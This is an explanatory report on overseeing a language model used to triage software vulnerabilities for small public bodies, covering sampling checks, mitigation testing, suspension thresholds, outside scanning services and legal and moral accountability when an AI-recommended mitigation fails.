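The team can also take cases it already knows the right answer to, such as flaws that looked minor and later entered KEV, and slip them into the queue. Someone has to remove the CVE number and reword the description, or the model's answer may come from its training data rather than from assessing the flaw. The same person has to keep a list of these cases and withdraw them before a colleague starts a repair. Preparing ten cases a month takes about two hours.

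Cases with known answers test the readers as well as the model. They can reveal that a colleague has begun approving deferrals without reading them, which a random sample might not show. But ten cases are too few to detect a small decline in accuracy. Even if the model gets all ten right, it could be getting up to 26 percent of such cases wrong.

A larger set of perhaps 50 old cases is useful for retesting whenever the model or the prompt changes. The program can run them all in minutes, and a person needs to read only the mistakes. One practitioner in *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* described retraining a model on the errors the team found. A council can't usually retrain a commercial model, but it can add corrected cases to the prompt as examples. It should then remove them from the test set, because the model has seen the answers.

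There is little field evidence for any of these human checks. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI alert screening and found that only a small subset came from working operations. There is even less evidence on vulnerability triage.

### Checking that a mitigation works

Closing a ticket doesn't show that the mitigation works. The technician may have changed the wrong machine or left the flaw reachable by another route.

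A rescan takes about ten minutes and can confirm that a patch changed the software's version or that a port no longer responds. If the team added a filtering rule or changed an account instead, the scanner will probably still report the flaw, because the version number is the same. The result also depends on where the scan starts. A scan from the internet can confirm that the planning records server is no longer public, but it can't show whether a computer in a branch office can still reach it.

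To test the blocked route, the technician should list the machine's open ports, then try to connect from every network that might reach it, including the branch offices and the visitors' Wi-Fi. This takes about an hour. If the mitigation is a filter, she should also try several versions of the attack, since many AI-written repairs that stopped the original exploit failed against variations. A real exploit could crash a fragile old server. A harmless connection attempt is safer there, but it shows only whether a route is open, not whether the filter would stop an attack.

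She should also test what has to keep working, such as backups, printing and the supplier's remote access.

Every mitigation needs an expiry date, because people add exceptions to firewall rules and forget why the rules exist. For a legacy system with no patch, 90 days is a reasonable starting point, but the team should review the mitigation sooner if the flaw enters KEV. When the mitigation expires, somebody repeats the tests and decides whether to keep, replace or remove it. This takes about 20 minutes if the original test is on record. Firewall changes should also trigger a retest, because a scheduled review won't catch a change made the day after.

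Before making any change, the technician should save the old settings and write down how to restore them. This takes five minutes for a firewall rule. Before restarting or upgrading an old server, she should also restore a recent backup on another machine, which could take half a day. The restore instructions should be on paper or somewhere else that staff can reach if the network goes down.

### A week for a team of three

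The council with 400 findings a week could arrange these checks as follows:

| When | Task | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every morning | Read KEV matches, suppliers' notices and tickets on which two runs disagreed | 2.75 a week |
| Monday | Read every deferred ticket on critical machines (about 20) | 2 |
| Tuesday | Read the ten deferred tickets with the highest EPSS scores | 1 |
| Wednesday | Judge 30 random deferred tickets before seeing the model's priority | 3 |
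| Thursday | Test new mitigations and review those about to expire | 2 |
| Friday | Settle disagreements and count mistakes, with all three present | 1.5 |
| Once a month | Prepare ten known cases | 0.5 a week |

This comes to 12.75 hours, or about a tenth of three full-time weeks. Two hours for mitigations is enough for one new measure and a couple of reviews, so a week with several urgent changes will take longer.

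One person can handle the queue, another can read the samples and the third can test mitigations. They should swap roles every month, and nobody should check a deferral that they approved. If someone is on leave, the team should drop the random sample before it drops the reading on critical machines. The team will then need longer to estimate the error rate.

For a smaller queue, the checks may not be worth the time. They take about nine hours a week, not counting the mitigation tests and the Friday meeting, which a team would need in some form anyway. A team with fewer than about 80 findings a week could read every ticket in that time, though it might still use a model to summarize them.

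### What to record for each decision

The program can fill in most of the record:

- the CVE, the machine and the date
- the exact model and prompt version
- the documents in the prompt, and the model's answers with their quotations
- the deadline from the fixed rule, and the KEV status and EPSS score on that day
- the reader's own judgement, if she made one before seeing the model's
- the final decision, who made it and the reason
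- any mitigation, its test results, its expiry date and how to undo it

A person should have to write only a sentence or two, which takes about a minute. Overruling the model should take no more typing than accepting its advice, because people correct fewer AI suggestions when correcting them takes extra effort.

Every six months, the team can take the flaws in the record that have since entered KEV and affect its own systems, and count how many the model had deferred. It can also count how many of these flaws EPSS would have ranked near the top on the dates the model assessed them. Ullah and colleagues recommend that researchers compare models with such baselines instead of reporting accuracy alone, and a council needs the same comparison. A small council may have only a handful of these flaws, so it will learn little about the error rate from the first few reviews, but it may still notice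 a type of flaw that the model repeatedly defers.

The records describe unpatched weaknesses, so they would be valuable to an attacker. The team should restrict access to them and keep a copy outside the systems they describe.

### When to suspend the tool

The team should set its limits before it starts, because it will be tempted to excuse a mistake once it depends on the tool. These limits assume that the council can tolerate wrongly deferring about 2 percent of tickets:

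- Three or more of the week's 30 random tickets were wrongly deferred. At a true rate of 2 percent, this would happen by chance in about one week in fifty. At 10 percent, it would happen in more than half of all weeks.
- The model got two of the month's ten known cases wrong. At a true error rate of 2 percent, this would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time.
- A deferred ticket on a critical machine should have had a three-day deadline. One such mistake is enough, whatever the overall rate.
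- The daily comparison failed to reopen a deferred ticket for a flaw in KEV. The check itself is then broken, and the team can't rely on earlier results until it knows why.
- The supplier changed the model, and nobody has run the old cases again.
- For two weeks running, more than a tenth of the flagged tickets reached Friday without a decision.

The last limit is based on what Ndichu and colleagues call the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. The one-tenth figure is a judgement, and a team could choose another. If nobody reads the flagged tickets, the model is effectively unsupervised.

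A team can suspend the tool without switching it off. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of AI autonomy, from fully manual to fully autonomous, and matches each to a role for people. The paper demonstrates the framework only in a simulated setting, but a small team could apply the basic idea by letting the model keep writing summaries while KEV, EPSS and the fixed rule set the priorities.

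The team should also recheck what the model deferred before the suspension, starting with critical machines. After correcting the cause, the team could read 59 new deferrals, which takes about six hours. If all of them are sound, that rules out error rates above 5 percent, and the team could restore the tool. Ruling out rates above 2 percent would take another nine hours, which can be spread over the next few weeks.

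### Outside help that still has funding

The most useful free check is CISA's external scanning. According to CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Services*, the agency scans an organization's fixed public internet addresses, sends it a weekly report and alerts it to urgent findings, including flaws that attackers are known to exploit. State and local governments can enroll by email. Scanning typically begins within three business days of completing sign-up, and the first report arrives within two weeks, so a council should enroll before it needs a mitigation checked. CISA also scans public web applications and can produce reports on demand.

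These scans give a small team an independent list of exposed machines to compare with its inventory. They cover only IPv4 addresses and can't detect internal systems. CISA says participants typically reduce their risk and exposure by 40 percent within a year, but doesn't explain on the page how it measured this. By June 2025, nearly 5,000 localities were using the scans, according to StateTech's *New CISA Data Highlights Agency’s Value* (2025).

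The service may become less reliable. CISA has lost about a third of its workforce (McKay, 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million and could lead to 900 more layoffs (Clark and Mannix, 2026, *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*).

CISA has already ended six other free assessments because of its workload, including the Cyber Resilience Reviews its regional staff performed (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). External scanning is not one of the six. The discontinued assessments had helped organizations understand their supply chain risks, security controls and ability to respond to incidents (Healey, 2026, *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments*). A council that relied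 on one of them as its yearly outside check will need to replace it.

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) can warn a council when attackers hit another member, and that warning might be a reason to reopen a deferred ticket. More than 18,500 government bodies used the center when it was free. It now charges for membership, but NACo's *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) reports that 16 states have memberships covering every level of government in the state. A council should check whether its state is one of them before paying.

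It is unclear whether federal grants can pay for membership. SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) says that state and local governments may buy individual services through a membership organization but may not pay fees that bundle several services. *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, an undated press release from the center's parent organization, CIS, says that grants can go toward both membership and services. A council should get a written answer from its state's grant administrator.

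It also can't count on new grant money. Congress extended the state and local cyber grant program to January 30, 2026 without funding new grants, according to StateTech's *Congress Revives State and Local Cyber Grants* (2025). State and local associations have since asked for $300 million a year, and SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026) describes bills in both chambers that would fund the program through 2033. In November, state officials were still asking Congress to reauthorize it.

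Neighboring councils could pool their checks without this money. If five councils use the same model and prompt and each reads 30 random deferrals a week, together they read 150 in a week, which would take one council five weeks. They could share the results without revealing which machines have the flaws. The combined figure would show how often the model goes wrong across the group, but an error in one council's inventory could go unnoticed, so each would have to keep checking its own critical machines.

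## Who is answerable when a recommended mitigation fails?

The public body that relied on the recommendation will usually have to answer for the harm. Its technician will probably have to explain what happened. The tool's vendor and the model's maker have usually limited their liability by contract. No court appears to have ruled on a case where a mitigation recommended by an AI model failed, so these conclusions are based on general rules on security, contracts and public bodies.

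### Four meanings of "answerable"

Being answerable for a decision can mean having to explain it, being legally liable for it, facing discipline over it, or having to repair the harm. All four rarely fall on the same person. For example, a technician may have to explain a mistake fully while an insurer pays for the damage.

The technician installed the filtering rule that a model had recommended for the council's unsupported records server, tested it against one published exploit and closed the ticket. An attacker then got in through a second interface that nobody had entered in the inventory. Suppose the attacker then copied residents' personal details from planning applications.

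| | Explaining | Legal liability | Discipline | Putting it right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | What she knew, asked and tested | Rarely personal | Possible | Helps with repairs |
| Security chief | Why one test was enough to close a ticket | Rarely personal | Possible | Directs the repairs |
| Head of the council | Why the server was still in use | Rarely personal, but the council may be liable | From councillors or voters | Finds the money and informs residents |
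| Tool's vendor | What the contract or a court requires | Usually capped by contract | Loss of the contract | Perhaps a refund |
| Model's maker | Very little | Unlikely | Loss of the vendor's business | Unlikely |

The vendor would have a good defense, since the rule was sensible for the server the council had described. To recover money, the council would have to show that the tool fell short of something the vendor had promised and that this caused the loss. That would be easier if the vendor had sold the tool as able to discover every interface by itself.

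If the vendor built its tool on another company's model, the council may have no contract with that company.

### US federal agencies

Federal law makes the head of the agency responsible for information security. *Federal agency responsibilities*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the head to provide protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm", including for systems that contractors run. The head delegates authority to a chief information officer, who appoints a senior security officer. The agency must also hold all its personnel accountable for following its security program.

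The statute is most detailed about an agency's duty to explain incidents. An agency must notify Congress within seven days of having good reason to believe that a major incident has occurred. Its annual report must describe the risk assessments it made before each major incident, whether the affected systems met security requirements at the time, and how the agency responded. A record only that the model recommended the mitigation would be a poor basis for that report.

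Agencies may also have to keep their exchanges with the model. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) covers how to decide whether AI inputs, outputs and audit trails are federal records. An agency that deleted the prompt behind a failed mitigation might therefore have destroyed a record it was required to keep.

The same statute requires agencies to comply with BOD 26-04, CISA's directive on repair deadlines. They have until December 7, 2026 to adopt those deadlines, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). According to Inside Privacy, each agency's policy must also set out clear roles and responsibilities and procedures for enforcement. A federal technician should therefore be able to find out in advance who is responsible for a decision.

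The directive is less helpful for a server like the council's. Wiley Rein points out that the guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch. The guidance treats patching as the normal fix and tells agencies to contact CISA about special cases. Taking the server off the internet would change its deadline, but a filtering rule probably would not, because people outside could still reach the server. An agency that installed only the rule might think it had dealt with the flaw while the deadline still applied.

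It isn't clear what happens to an agency that misses a deadline. The previous directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalize those that were late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

The White House memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies to let their heads delegate "accountability for risk acceptance" to appropriate officials. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or critical infrastructure. A system remains in this category even if a person approves each decision.

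A model that suggests firewall rules for planning records probably isn't high-impact, but one that is used to choose which flaws to repair in a dam's control system might well be. For high-impact uses, the agency must test the system before deployment, train its operators and monitor the results. Someone who did not work on the system must review the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must see that reviewer's comments and sign. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. Small pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them.

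The memorandum's definition of AI includes even simple machine learning but excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. Among triage tools, the statistical score EPSS would count as AI, but the SSVC decision tree would not. A program that applies the tree to answers from a language model would be partly covered.

Vought also states that the memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public. A resident whose data leaked couldn't sue an agency for skipping the impact assessment. The requirement to offer people a human review of AI-enabled decisions wouldn't help much either, because residents can't appeal a firewall rule they don't know about.

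Separate rules cover how agencies buy AI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes one of them, a companion memorandum called M-25-22. A later memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to require language model vendors to follow the administration's principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Agencies must also give staff a way to report outputs that break those principles. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. An agency could perhaps complain under it about a model that invented a web address, but it provides no remedy for the failed filtering rule, because that rule contained no falsehood.

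The Federation of American Scientists has found that agencies and vendors struggle to reconcile such guidance with ordinary procurement rules, particularly over when to assess the risks. If they assess them only after signing the contract, the agency has lost most of its power to change the terms.

People harmed by a breach at a federal agency may have a claim against the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence suits but excludes decisions that involve policy discretion. That exclusion does not cover an employee who ignored a mandatory instruction, so a missed deadline under BOD 26-04 might weaken the government's defense, though no court appears to have decided that. Another provision generally stops people from suing the employee personally.

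The breach of the Office of Personnel Management, which the government disclosed in 2015, shows how the four kinds of answerability can fall on different parties at different times. Attackers stole background-check records on about 21.5 million people. The agency's leaders had to explain themselves to Congress and its director resigned, but they did not pay for the breach themselves. The government paid for identity protection. In 2022, seven years after the disclosure, the government and a contractor agreed to a $63 million settlement, less than $3 for each person affected, though only people who had lost money or time could claim.

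### States, counties and cities

The duties of state and local bodies come mostly from state law. A resident generally can't win damages from a state unless the state has agreed to such suits. Counties, cities and school districts have less protection. State tort claims laws typically permit some claims against them, cap the damages and exempt decisions about policy and spending from liability.

A council's decision to postpone replacing the records server for another year looks like the kind of spending choice these laws protect. Closing a ticket after an inadequate test looks more like an ordinary mistake at work, which they often protect less. In either case, the laws usually shield an employee who was careless on the job, but not one who acted maliciously. The exact limits vary by state, so the council's lawyer should know them before an incident.

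Immunity doesn't stop people from suing. Parrott, writing for the South Carolina site FITSNews, describes a class action filed in September 2025 against Lexington-Richland School District Five after a ransomware attack that June exposed the data of more than 31,000 students and employees. The plaintiffs accused the district of negligence, inadequate security and slow notification. Even a district that wins such a case has to pay lawyers and produce its records.

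Federal deadlines could matter in a case like that, although they don't bind the district. Wiley Rein warns that people may misread the directive as a patching schedule for every organization. A plaintiff might argue that the directive shows what reasonable care looks like. The argument would be stronger against a council that had adopted the deadlines as its own policy and then missed them. A small team that wants to use the deadlines should describe them as targets and write down how it handles exceptions.

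Some state laws protect particular kinds of security work. The Louisiana Board of Regents (2022) summarizes one that protects organizations from liability when they monitor their own networks and share information about threats with appropriate bodies. As summarized, the law does not cover choosing a weak firewall rule.

Other states have mainly added duties to plan and report. Under a 2025 Ohio law, local governments must adopt a cybersecurity program and report an incident to the state within seven days. They may pay a ransom only if their legislative body formally approves the payment. In the same year, New York began requiring municipalities to report incidents within 72 hours. Such laws make local bodies explain more, but they do little to compensate residents.

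### The United Kingdom

In a UK government department, the permanent secretary is normally the accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses public money and manages its risks. The Public Accounts Committee may question the accounting officer, often after a critical report by the National Audit Office, but the accounting officer does not pay damages. Councils have no accounting officer and divide similar duties between a chief executive, a finance officer and a monitoring officer, who reports unlawful conduct.

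The legal duty most likely to apply to the records server comes from data protection law. The council must take appropriate measures to protect personal data, and residents can claim compensation if its failure to do so harms them. The Information Commissioner can fine public bodies but has preferred to reprimand them. In July 2024 the commissioner reprimanded Hackney council in London over a 2020 attack in which hackers encrypted 440,000 files. The council's failings included not applying patches to every device. The Electoral Commission received a reprimand the same month, after attackers exploited flaws in its email server for which patches had been available for months.

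Those reprimands explained publicly what had gone wrong, but they did not compensate anyone. A fine would not either, because fines go to the Treasury.

Suppliers can be directly answerable too. In March 2025 the commissioner fined Advanced Computer Software, which ran systems for the National Health Service, about £3.1 million after a ransomware attack. The company's failings included poor patching and gaps in its vulnerability scanning. That precedent would be relevant if a contractor had been running the records server and holding the data, but much less relevant to a vendor whose tool only suggested a rule.

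Britain's dedicated cyber law doesn't cover most councils. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 apply to essential services such as energy and water. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend similar duties to data centers and larger managed service providers, but not to government departments or councils as such. It also left many details to later regulations. A council therefore mainly needs to know whether and when its IT contractor will come under the new duties.

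### The European Union

The EU comes closest to making senior managers answer personally for security. Under NIS2, its 2022 directive on cybersecurity, the management of a covered organization must approve and oversee its security measures and take training. National law must make it possible to hold managers liable for breaches of these duties. The measures must include vulnerability handling and supplier risk management. After a significant incident, the organization must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

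These rules are softer for public bodies. NIS2 leaves existing national rules on the liability of officials in place, and each country may decide whether to fine public administrations at all. In serious cases, regulators can ask for a temporary ban on a company's chief executive, but they can't use that power against public administrations. The directive covers central government and some regional bodies. Each country decides whether to include local ones, so a town has to check its own country's law to see whether it is covered. Countries had to put the directive into national law by October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission was still pursuing 19 that had not fully done so.

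The EU's AI Act offers limited help here. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure. Under the Act's explanatory text, components meant solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, so a vulnerability triage tool would normally fall outside this category, even in a water utility. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, and the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, but the timing makes little difference to such a tool.

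Since August 2025, the Act has required makers of general-purpose models to provide documentation on a new model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it. In the records server case, the tool's vendor would receive this documentation, and the council would have to ask the vendor for it.

EU data protection law is more useful to residents, who can claim compensation for harm. In a 2023 case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organization has to prove its measures were appropriate. A council that couldn't show why it chose the filtering rule, or how it tested the rule, would have trouble proving that. The court also held that a person's fear that someone will misuse their data can count as harm.

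New EU product liability rules treat software as a product, so its maker can be liable for a defect without having been negligent. The rules apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and compensate individuals for injuries, damaged property and lost data. They don't cover property or data used only for professional purposes, so the council couldn't use them to recover the cost of its own server.

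### What vendors promise and disclaim

Most software contracts limit the vendor's liability by providing the product "as is", making the customer responsible for checking its output, excluding indirect losses and capping liability for other losses.

OpenAI's consumer terms from December 2024 required users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. They capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or the user's payments over the previous twelve months. Anthropic's commercial terms have also left customers to judge whether an output suits their purpose, and have capped most claims at twelve months' fees. The security company CrowdStrike states in its standard terms that it does not guarantee it will find all of a customer's threats and vulnerabilities. Vendors revise these terms often, so a council needs to keep a copy of the version it agreed to.

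The liability caps are tiny compared with the possible loss. At the prices in Empirical Security's test, scoring 500 flaws once a day with one model would cost about $2,900 a year. If a failed mitigation led to a break-in that cost $500,000, a cap of twelve months' fees would cover about 0.6 percent of the loss.

A customer can sometimes get around a liability cap by proving gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care. After a faulty CrowdStrike update grounded thousands of its flights in July 2024, Delta Air Lines sued for losses of about $500 million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a gross negligence claim. Delta had strong facts to start from, because CrowdStrike had sent out the update that crashed the computers. The council would have a weaker case, because its technician chose to install the rule and the rule did what the vendor said it would.

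English law also limits disclaimers. A vendor can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and many other exclusions in standard terms have to be reasonable. A court might still find a low liability cap reasonable for a cheap advisory tool.

When vendors do make amends, they tend to refund part of the fee. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay the last installment of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. Deloitte had used a language model to help prepare the report, which contained invented references. A refund is a reasonable remedy for a bad report, but it wouldn't come close to covering the cost of rebuilding a network after a mitigation fails.

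A small council can rarely negotiate a high cap, though a state or a group of councils buying together might. Some cheaper terms would still help with explaining:

- notice before the vendor changes the underlying model
- access to the logs of what the tool received and recommended
- a duty to cooperate with an investigation
- a plain statement of what the tool doesn't check, such as other open ports

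Insurance will often pay for more of the repair than the vendor does, provided the council described its systems accurately when it applied. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an electronics company that had suffered a ransomware attack, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The two sides then agreed to cancel the policy. A council risks the same dispute if it tells its insurer it has isolated all unsupported systems when one of them has only a filter in front of it.

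### The Louisiana fire district's suit

St. George Fire Protection District No. 2, near Baton Rouge, is suing its former IT security provider, General Informatics, over a break-in discovered in December 2023. None of the published allegations involves AI, but this is the closest type of case available because a small public body is trying to make an outside firm pay for security that failed.

The district hired the firm in February 2021 for services including monitoring and patch checks, according to WAFB's *St. George fire district sues IT company over cyberattack*. The contract required work "in accordance with the generally accepted standards of good computer systems maintenance". The district alleges that its servers were unpatched and that the firm made no backups, although the district paid for them every month. It also claims that the firm used the same remote-access password for several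 clients and kept using it after learning in November 2023 that it was compromised.

The attackers took over the domain controllers. Coffman (2026) reports in *La. FD sues cybersecurity firm after hackers infiltrate network* that the district had to replace its servers, switches, firewalls and backups. A state emergency team spent five months reviewing the network. The district says that General Informatics then billed it for repair work and the firm's own legal fees.

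Two of the news reports date the suit to May 23, 2026, but WAFB's date of March 20 is more likely because General Informatics responded in court on May 18. The firm asked the judge to dismiss the case as premature or send it to arbitration, a private process that would replace the jury trial the district wants. WBRZ's *St. George Fire sues cybersecurity company* (2026) confirms that the court scheduled a hearing for July 13. Nobody appears to have reported the outcome or any ruling on whether the firm did anything wrong.

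So far, the district and the state have borne most of the costs. The district rebuilt its network and the state supplied experts more than two years before the suit. The firm lost the contract in May 2024. If the dispute goes to arbitration, other fire districts may never learn how the arbitrator judged the firm's work.

The contract wording would matter in a case about AI. General Informatics promised a standard of work and was responsible for maintaining the systems. If a firm with a similar contract installed a model's filtering rule without looking for other routes, its client could argue that the work fell below the accepted standard of maintenance. Blaming the model would probably not help the firm much, because its promise covered the work however it was done. A vendor that sells only recommendations has made no such promise, so a council that wants someone else to carry the risk should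 buy maintenance as well as advice.

### Whom organizations hold accountable

Security staff report that the blame usually goes to a person. ISC2's *Rethinking AI Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026) is a survey of 856 cybersecurity professionals who use AI at work, which this professional association carried out in May. Slides from NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026), a webinar, give the answers to a question about what happens when an action recommended by AI leads to an incorrect outcome:

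| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| A human decision-maker is accountable | 50% |
| It varies with severity or impact | 21% |
| The organization fixes the issue but holds no person or role accountable | 8% |
| Unclear who is accountable, if anyone | 10% |
| Has not experienced this | 11% |

About 18 percent therefore reported unclear ownership or none. The 8 percent who said that nobody is held accountable may not all work in careless organizations, because some security teams review mistakes without blaming individuals so that staff will admit to them. These teams still explain the failure and repair the damage, but they don't discipline anyone.

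The 50 percent figure is also hard to interpret because "a human decision-maker" could mean the technician who followed the advice, the manager who bought the tool or the official who accepted the risk. The survey covered security professionals in general, so its results may not apply to small public bodies.

Only 11 percent of respondents said they had not seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes, so ISC2 concludes that the other 89 percent had. The 89 percent figure is probably too high, because someone who had never seen such a failure could still have answered that accountability was unclear.

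Twenty-four percent of respondents said their employers often or very often expected them to act on AI security outputs without fully understanding how the AI produced them, and another 40 percent said this happened sometimes. This bears on fairness because an employer that expects this and then punishes an employee for a bad result has asked her to take a risk she had no means of judging.

### Is it fair to blame the technician?

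Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation and society, named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what went wrong.

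One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but its indicator light went out as if it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had signaled it to close. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, but later investigation also found serious problems with the plant's design and the operators' training. The technician's exploit test misled her in a similar way, because she took one blocked route to mean that the server was safe.

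The comparison is limited because the Three Mile Island operators could not easily see the valve, whereas the technician could have listed the server's open ports in a few minutes. Some of the responsibility is fairly hers. Her share depends on whether anyone had told her to check other routes and how many other tickets she had that day.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes a broader objection. It examines 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. People mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require, because they can't reliably tell good algorithmic advice from bad. The policies also make it easier for agencies to adopt poor algorithms, since officials can point to the human check as a safeguard. When the algorithm fails, the blame shifts to the frontline worker.

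The experiments on automation bias broadly support the first part of this. But Green's conclusion is easier to apply to a system that scores people, where the right answer may stay unknown for years, than to a filtering rule. A technician can test whether a port is open without relying on her impression of the model. Human oversight of mitigations can work if it means specific tests that somebody has time to do. A policy that only requires a human to review all AI recommendations deserves Green's criticism.

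The obvious reply to Elish and Green is that somebody must be answerable for the decision. A model can't be questioned by a committee, dismissed or made to pay for a new server. If the council could blame the software for the break-in, nobody would have much reason to check the next server for a second interface. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar excuse in 2024. Air Canada's website chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about refunds, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

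Elish and Green could accept that reply, because they object to who ends up answering for a failure, not to the idea that someone should. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works, and that the public should then be able to review the case. This puts the main burden on the institution, before anyone installs the algorithm.

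A two-person team can't run a public review for every firewall rule, but it could ask the council's management to approve the tool's use once, based on a short written case, and then handle individual mitigations under agreed rules. That would still be a better defense than telling a technician to be careful.

In the records server case, it would be fair to divide responsibility according to what each person could have changed. The technician should explain what she asked the model and what she tested. Disciplining her would be fair if the council had required her to check for other routes and given her time to do it, and she had skipped the check, but not if she had followed the office's normal practice. Accountability may make people check more carefully, but a rule that punishes every bad outcome could lead staff to hide mistakes or escalate everything.

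The security chief sets the requirements for closing a ticket, and should answer for a procedure that required only one test. The head of the council should answer for keeping the server in use for years after its support ended in 2021, and for deciding how many people would look after it. A log that recorded only who closed the ticket would not include either of them.

The decision record can correct this if it names both the person who did the work and the person who accepted the remaining risk. For an ordinary patch, these may be the same person. For an unsupported server holding residents' data, someone with the authority to replace the server or switch it off should accept the risk and sign the record before the technician closes the ticket.
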